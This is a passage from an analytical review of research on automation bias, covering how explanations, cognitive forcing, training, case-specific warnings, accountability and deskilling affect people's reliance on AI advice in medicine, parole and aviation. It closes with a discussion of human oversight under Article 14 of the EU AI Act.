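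This could be why an explanation helps one reader and misleads another, but the experiment doesn't show that the charts caused more errors. The researchers could randomly assign who saw the charts, but not who found the AI transparent. The charts raised perceived transparency only modestly (0.192), so their effect on errors through this route was about 0.03 (0.192 × 0.173). The simple correlation between seeing a chart and making these errors was 0.105, too small to be significant with 200 people.

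People also rated the AI after the task. Someone who had often followed it might have rated it as competent to justify doing so, in which case the errors would have led to the trust.

### Warnings about bias in parole decisions

Daish and colleagues tested explanations that warned about the AI's faults, whereas the explanations above gave reasons for an answer. They asked 48 Americans to decide whether to grant parole to fictional prisoners in three conditions: alone, with an AI's recommendation, and with a recommendation and a chart of how biased the AI was against Black or white people. The order of the conditions varied between participants.

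The charts made no significant difference to automation bias, measured as agreement with the AI, whether its advice was right or wrong. People agreed with 58.9% of recommendations without the charts and 56.6% with them (p = 0.305). The AI was right half the time, but the charts could not help people tell when. The researchers generated the amounts of bias at random, so a recommendation with a high-bias warning was as likely to be right as any other.

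Daish and colleagues report that people made fairer decisions with the charts. The average difference between a participant's accuracy on Black and white prisoners fell from 26.6 points when working alone to 16.7 with the AI and 11.1 with the charts. However, participants made only 8 decisions alone, compared with 16 with the AI and 32 with the charts, and a percentage based on fewer decisions varies more by chance. Participants with no bias who were right 60% of the time would show average differences of about 27, 20 and 14 points by chance. The researchers ran a simulation before the study and judged that the unequal numbers of decisions would not matter, but this calculation suggests that they could account for the whole improvement.

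### Why the results conflict

Counting positive and negative studies doesn't resolve these conflicts. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a 2026 review, found that explanations had a positive effect on decisions in 23 of the 34 studies that measured this, and increased trust in 24 of 33. Only six studies measured safety, of which two found a positive effect and two a negative one, and the results on trust can't make up for this lack of safety studies.

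*Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration* (Romeo and Conti, 2026) reviews 35 studies. It concludes that explanations can strengthen misplaced trust if they are too technical or too simple, especially among inexperienced users, and that the effort of verifying the AI's output also affects automation bias.

An explanation reduces the effort of checking (*c*) if it directs the reader to something they can look at quickly. This may be why lists of concepts seemed to help people with the fraudulent emails in Bogani and colleagues' experiment. But a quick check is useful only if it has a good chance of catching an error (*d*), and that depends partly on skill. A lay person who reads that a mole is lopsided can confirm it in a second and still be misled, because they don't know, as a dermatologist does, how often harmless moles look like that.

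Fluent text can lower the error rate that readers expect (*e*), as in the invoice example. Xu and colleagues think a complete, well-written explanation can give lay readers an illusion of understanding, whereas readers have to compare similar photographs themselves. Their results only partly fit this account, because people also followed more errors when shown the photographs than when shown the prediction alone.

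The loss from an error (*L*) is small for most people in online experiments. In the car-price experiment, for example, nobody had to buy the car. People who hold the AI responsible may also have less reason to prevent a mistake, because they don't feel answerable for it. Doctors have much more to lose in real work than in an experiment, so they may check more carefully, although they also have less time.

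Some of the disagreement probably comes from differences in the AI's accuracy rather than from the explanations. Making people follow the AI's advice more often will tend to raise their accuracy if the AI is right on 10 cases out of 12, but may not if it is right only half the time. Researchers could therefore reach opposite conclusions about the same explanation unless they report separately how it affects people's responses to right and wrong advice.

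## Ways to reduce automation bias

A remedy that makes people more suspicious of an AI's advice may help them catch its errors (raising *q* in the team accuracy formula), but may also lead them to reject advice that is right (lowering *p*). With an AI of accuracy *a*, the team does better only when

(1 − a) × (rise in q) > a × (fall in p).

If an AI is right 90% of the time, a drop of one percentage point in users' accuracy when its advice is right cancels a gain of nine points when its advice is wrong. In the review by Raees and Papangelis, attempts to make reliance more appropriate had a positive effect in seven studies, a negative effect in five and no explicit effect in six.

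### When the advice appears

Cognitive forcing makes people think before they accept advice. The idea comes from medicine, where checklists and diagnostic time-outs interrupt a doctor's quick first judgement. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, argue that AI users need something similar because they rarely study each explanation. Instead, they form a general impression of the AI's competence, which the mere presence of explanations can improve.

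The researchers tested this with 199 online workers, who looked at photographs of meals. Participants had to remove the ingredient with the most carbohydrate and replace it with a low-carbohydrate ingredient of similar flavour, choosing each from a list of about ten. A simulated AI listed the ingredients it recognised and suggested replacements, with figures for carbohydrate and flavour. For 3 of every 12 meals, it failed to recognise the main source of carbohydrate and suggested replacing something else. Participants could catch this error by noticing, for instance, that rice was on the plate but not on the AI's list.

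Some participants had no AI, and some saw the advice and explanation immediately. The others had one of three forcing rules:

- they answered first, then saw the advice and could change their answer;
- they waited 30 seconds for the advice;
- they saw the advice only if they clicked a button.

The table shows how often participants removed the right ingredient. The last column is an estimate from the other two.

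| | All meals | AI wrong | AI right (estimated) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 42% | 49% | 40% |
| Advice shown immediately | 56% | 8% | 72% |
| Cognitive forcing | 57% | 27% | 67% |

Cognitive forcing reduced over-reliance. When the AI chose the wrong ingredient, participants followed it 48% of the time with forcing and 64% without. But even with forcing, participants did much worse on these meals than people who had no AI, and forcing did not significantly change accuracy across all the meals.

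Forcing raised accuracy by an estimated 19 points on the quarter of meals where the AI was wrong, but seems to have lowered it by about five points on the rest. The researchers did not test this loss, and it could be due to chance. If both effects are real and stay constant, forcing improves accuracy only when the AI is right less than about 79% of the time.

The three rules did not differ significantly, so the experiment can't show which is best. Buçinca and colleagues suggest using forcing only when it is likely to improve the decision, which would also save users time.

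They also report that people liked the most effective designs least. Participants rated the forcing designs as more complex (2.95 against 2.64 on a five-point scale), but their average trust and willingness to use the system were not significantly lower. The claim is based mainly on correlations, in which people who gave lower trust and preference ratings did better when the AI was wrong. People who notice several errors have good reason to trust the AI less, so catching errors may have caused some of the dislike.

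People who enjoy effortful thinking, a trait psychologists call need for cognition, seemed to benefit more from the forcing designs. The researchers split participants into an upper and a lower half by this trait. On meals where the AI was wrong, forcing raised the share who got both choices right from 2% to 11% in the upper half and from 3% to 6% in the lower half. Only the upper half's increase was significant. However, both halves became much better at finding the ingredient to remove, rising from 8% to 29% in the upper half and from 9% to 26% in the lower. The researchers did not report a direct test of whether one half gained more than the other. The upper half also trusted and liked the forcing designs less.

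Other experiments have varied only whether people see the AI's opinion before or after forming their own. In *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process*, Spanish adults judged whether defendants were guilty, with incorrect support from an AI. They were less accurate when they saw this support before making their own judgement. Everett, Bunning and colleagues gave 70 clinicians a system in which the clinician and the AI assessed each case independently and the AI then compared the two assessments. Clinicians averaged 85% when the AI's opinion came first and 82% when their own did, but the difference was not significant. Those with only conventional resources averaged 75%.

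Answering before seeing the AI's advice seems to protect people mainly when the advice is wrong. It may also make them stick to their own mistakes, as clinicians often did in a study by Cabitza and colleagues. Xu and colleagues found no clear difference in final accuracy between answering before and after seeing the advice.

### How much the system shows

Designers can also make people think by leaving out part of an explanation for them to work out. In *Cognitive Forcing for Better Decision-Making* (2025), de Jong, Paananen and colleagues found that these partial explanations reduced over-reliance. For example, an X-ray system could direct a doctor to the lower right lung without naming what it had detected there, so she would have to look at the film to make sense of the explanation. But if she overlooked a faint shadow that the full explanation would have named, she might reject a correct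 diagnosis.

A system can also give the explanation but withhold the recommendation. Gajos and Mamykina tested this in *Do People Engage Cognitively with AI?* (2022), using three experiments on choosing healthy meals. Participants who saw both a recommendation and an explanation made better choices than people without help, whether the AI's answer came before or after their own, but their later unaided choices did not improve. Participants who saw only the explanation made better choices and also learned.

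When a system gives an explanation without a recommendation, people have no ready-made answer to accept, but the explanation can still lead them to one. A doctor who reads "consolidation, air bronchogram, normal heart size" will probably think of pneumonia, and a false detection would mislead her almost as easily as a wrong diagnosis.

An AI that gives advice only on request doesn't influence people who don't ask, but most people may ask. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that about 70% of participants in a trial with physicians in Pakistan chose to consult ChatGPT.

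### Training

Ihsan Ayyub Qazi and colleagues ran a trial in the summer of 2025 to test whether physicians trained in AI would still follow a language model's mistakes. The 44 participants in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* had all completed 20 hours of training on what language models can do, how to write prompts and how to evaluate the output critically.

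Each physician had 75 minutes to diagnose six fictitious patients from written descriptions and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. Half the physicians received the original recommendations. For the other half, the researchers had planted errors in three of the six. The reviewers who scored the answers didn't know which group each physician was in. According to the trial's registration, *Trust or Verify?* (2025), physicians earned points for their diagnoses, for the evidence they gave for and against each one, and for the next steps they proposed.

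| | Original recommendations | Errors in three of six | Adjusted difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic reasoning score | 84.9% | 73.3% | 14.0 points |
| Accuracy of first-choice diagnosis | 90.5% | 76.1% | 18.3 points |

Both differences were highly significant. If the scores cover all six patients and the groups did equally well on the three patients whose advice was unaltered, the planted errors lowered the reasoning score by about 28 points on the other three.

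The 28-point difference combines the harm of wrong advice with the loss of correct advice, because the comparison group received correct advice for the same patients. A physician who would have missed a diagnosis without AI still adds to the difference if correct advice would have corrected her. The trial had no group without AI to separate the two effects, so the 28 points don't measure how much worse the errors made physicians than they would have been alone.

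The study had no untrained group for comparison, so the training may have prevented some errors. But the physicians were still vulnerable to automation bias after a much longer course than many hospitals would have time to give. A hospital therefore shouldn't treat a completed course as proof that its doctors can catch an AI's errors.

Professional experience does not eliminate automation bias either. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI. The first ten suggestions were correct, to establish the system's credibility, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from about 80% to 20% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82% to 46% among very experienced ones.

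Those first ten suggestions gave the radiologists practice with an AI that never failed. Trainers could instead include errors in the practice cases. *Artificial Intelligence to Facilitate SEP-1 Measure Compliance and Fluid Management in Sepsis* recommends such simulations for clinicians. Bahner, Hüper and Manzey tested the idea in *Misuse of automated decision aids* (2008), with 24 people who ran a simulated industrial plant. Participants who had seen the automated aid fail during training later checked its diagnoses more thoroughly, but still did not check everything they should have.

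More checking helps only if people then make the right choice. If half of the practice cases contain errors, doctors may learn to doubt a system that is right 95% of the time in their hospital. Trainers could avoid this by telling doctors the real error rate and scoring both the errors they catch and the correct advice they reject.

### Warnings about particular cases

Training can teach doctors that an AI makes mistakes, but it can't show them which recommendations are wrong. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) tested warnings specific to each case. They gave 72 trained physicians six cases with recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, and planted errors in the recommendations for three of them. Half the physicians also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and, for each case, a numerical accuracy rating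 with a traffic light. The rating was an average from three language models of different families.

Physicians with the warnings scored 7.6 points higher (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). This is one of the more promising results, but the physicians saw the benchmark figure and the traffic light together, so the trial can't show which helped. The summary also doesn't report results separately for right and wrong recommendations.

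The traffic light was in effect a second opinion from three other models, so it added information as well as a reason to think. Planted errors may be unusually easy for such models to detect, but when ChatGPT makes its own mistake, other models may make the same one and give it a green light.

False alarms also matter more when errors are rare. Suppose the light turns red for 80% of wrong recommendations and 10% of right ones. If half the recommendations are wrong, as in the trial, 100 recommendations produce an average of 40 correct warnings and 5 false alarms. If only 5% are wrong, they produce an average of 4 correct warnings and 9.5 false alarms, so a doctor who rejected everything marked red would discard more right advice than wrong. She should treat a red light as a reason to check the recommendation. In the experiment by Fregosi and colleagues, low stated confidence led people to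 reject correct advice, which suggests that a red light could have the same effect.

### Who answers for the decision

Accountability is the obligation to explain and justify a decision. *Check the box!*, a study of AI advice in hiring, distinguishes it from responsibility, the duty to carry out a task. People can feel less responsible for a task when they share it with others, and the same may happen when they share it with a machine.

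*The ameliorating effects of accountability on automation bias* (Burdick, Skitka and colleagues, 1996) tested accountability as a remedy with two groups of participants. In *Accountability and Automation Bias* (2000), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick held students accountable for different parts of their performance in a simulated flight task. Those accountable for their overall performance or decision accuracy made fewer automation bias errors.

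The results for professional pilots were weaker. *Automation Bias*, by Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, found that making pilots accountable had no significant effect on their performance in a flight simulator. Pilots who already felt accountable checked the automation more and made fewer errors, but they may have been more careful people to begin with. Perhaps most pilots already feel so accountable at work that an experimenter can't add much.

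Telling people they are responsible for a decision may not be enough to make them feel accountable. In the hiring study, participants who read that the system could make errors checked its recommendations more closely, but those who read that they were responsible did not.

Accountability may also make people more likely to accept the AI's answer. If a hospital asks doctors to justify a decision only when they overrule the system, accepting its advice becomes the easier choice. Beck and colleagues saw a similar effect when they made participants correct every figure they rejected. The hospital could instead ask for reasons in a random sample of cases, whether or not the doctor had agreed with the AI.

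### How the work is organised

Adding a second person did not reduce automation bias in one experiment. Skitka describes the experiment, which compared pairs of people with individuals in the simulated flight task, in *Automation*, a report for NASA. According to the published account, *Automation bias and errors* (2000), pairs were as likely as individuals to miss events that the computer did not report and to follow its wrong instructions. Each person may have left the checking to the other, or both may have relied on the same computer.

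A second doctor who reads the film without seeing the AI's answer would provide more independent evidence, but it would take another doctor's time. The hospital would still need a good way to settle disagreements. Medical Economics reports that when AI alone outperformed people, having a person check its work made the results worse.

Organisations can also give people regular turns at doing the task themselves. In a 1996 flight simulation by Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy, participants monitored an automated engine system. Those who took over the engine task for ten minutes midway through were better at noticing the automation's failures afterwards. Handling some cases without AI might help doctors stay alert in the same way, but the patients in those cases would lose whatever benefit the AI provides.

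### Loss of skill

People may also need to do some work without the AI so that they can still check its output. A doctor who no longer looks for disease herself may become worse at recognising it, and then checking carefully won't be enough to catch the AI's mistakes.

Bjelogrlic and colleagues cite *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń and colleagues, 2025) as evidence that this happens. The study examined records from four Polish centres that began using AI to highlight possible growths in the bowel. The centres did not use the AI in every procedure, so the study could compare unaided colonoscopies from the three months before the AI was introduced with those from the three months after.

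Before the doctors began using the AI, they found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 226 of 795 unaided colonoscopies (28.4%). Afterwards, they found at least one in 145 of 648 unaided colonoscopies (22.4%). The six-percentage-point fall was significant and remained so after the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex and other differences. The doctors were all experienced, and each had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

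The before-and-after design leaves other explanations open. The study did not randomly assign patients to the two periods, and after the AI arrived, those examined without it may have differed from those examined with it. Critics also pointed out that the total number of colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382, so tired or hurried doctors may have missed more. Three months is a short time for such experienced doctors to lose a skill. They may instead have become used to waiting for the AI's prompt and paid less attention without it.

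A randomised study could distinguish between some of these explanations by having only some doctors use the AI, while all the doctors continued to do some colonoscopies without it. Until then, the Polish study is a good reason for hospitals to keep measuring how well their doctors do without AI. Participants in the Geneva workshops wanted people to be able to request human review of automated decisions, but such reviews do little good if the reviewers have lost their skills.

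### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to be designed so that people can oversee them effectively. This includes enabling overseers to remain aware of automation bias, "the possible tendency of automatically relying or over-relying" on the output, particularly when the system gives recommendations for human decisions. Overseers must also be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output correctly and overrule it.

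The EU AI Act places the duties on organisations. *The Bidirectional Relationship Between XAI and Regulation* (Hummel, Stenberg et al., 2026) explains that the main ones are the provider, which develops the system and puts it on the market, and the deployer, such as a hospital that uses it. The provider must design the system for oversight, and Article 26 requires the deployer to assign that oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. Little in the Act concerns the doctor who reads the system's advice, although she makes the decision.

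These duties do not apply yet. According to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), an amending law that took effect on 27 July 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act itself lists as high-risk, such as hiring and credit scoring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products already subject to EU safety law, such as medical devices.

The evidence suggests that awareness alone is a weak remedy. The students in the 1999 flight-task experiment, which Skitka's report also covers, had the awareness that Article 14 asks for. They had been told that the computer could be wrong, and on average they estimated that its instructions were about 82% accurate, when the true figure was 94%. Yet all but one followed at least one wrong instruction without checking the gauges.

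More specific instruction has sometimes helped. In the experiment with pairs and individuals, training about automation bias reduced commission errors but not omission errors. *Aircrews and Automation Bias* (2001), by Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, tested such training with professional crews and found that neither the training nor on-screen prompts to verify the automation had any effect. *Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition* (2026) tested warnings with people who classified tissue samples, first with a biased AI and then alone. The warnings reduced how much of the AI's bias people acquired.

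Awareness is therefore worth having, but a provider could meet a narrow reading of that clause with an on-screen warning, and few of these results suggest that a warning would be enough. Regulators could use the Act's wider requirement for effective oversight to also ask providers to test systems with typical users, and to report how often those users catch the AI's errors and how often they reject its correct advice.
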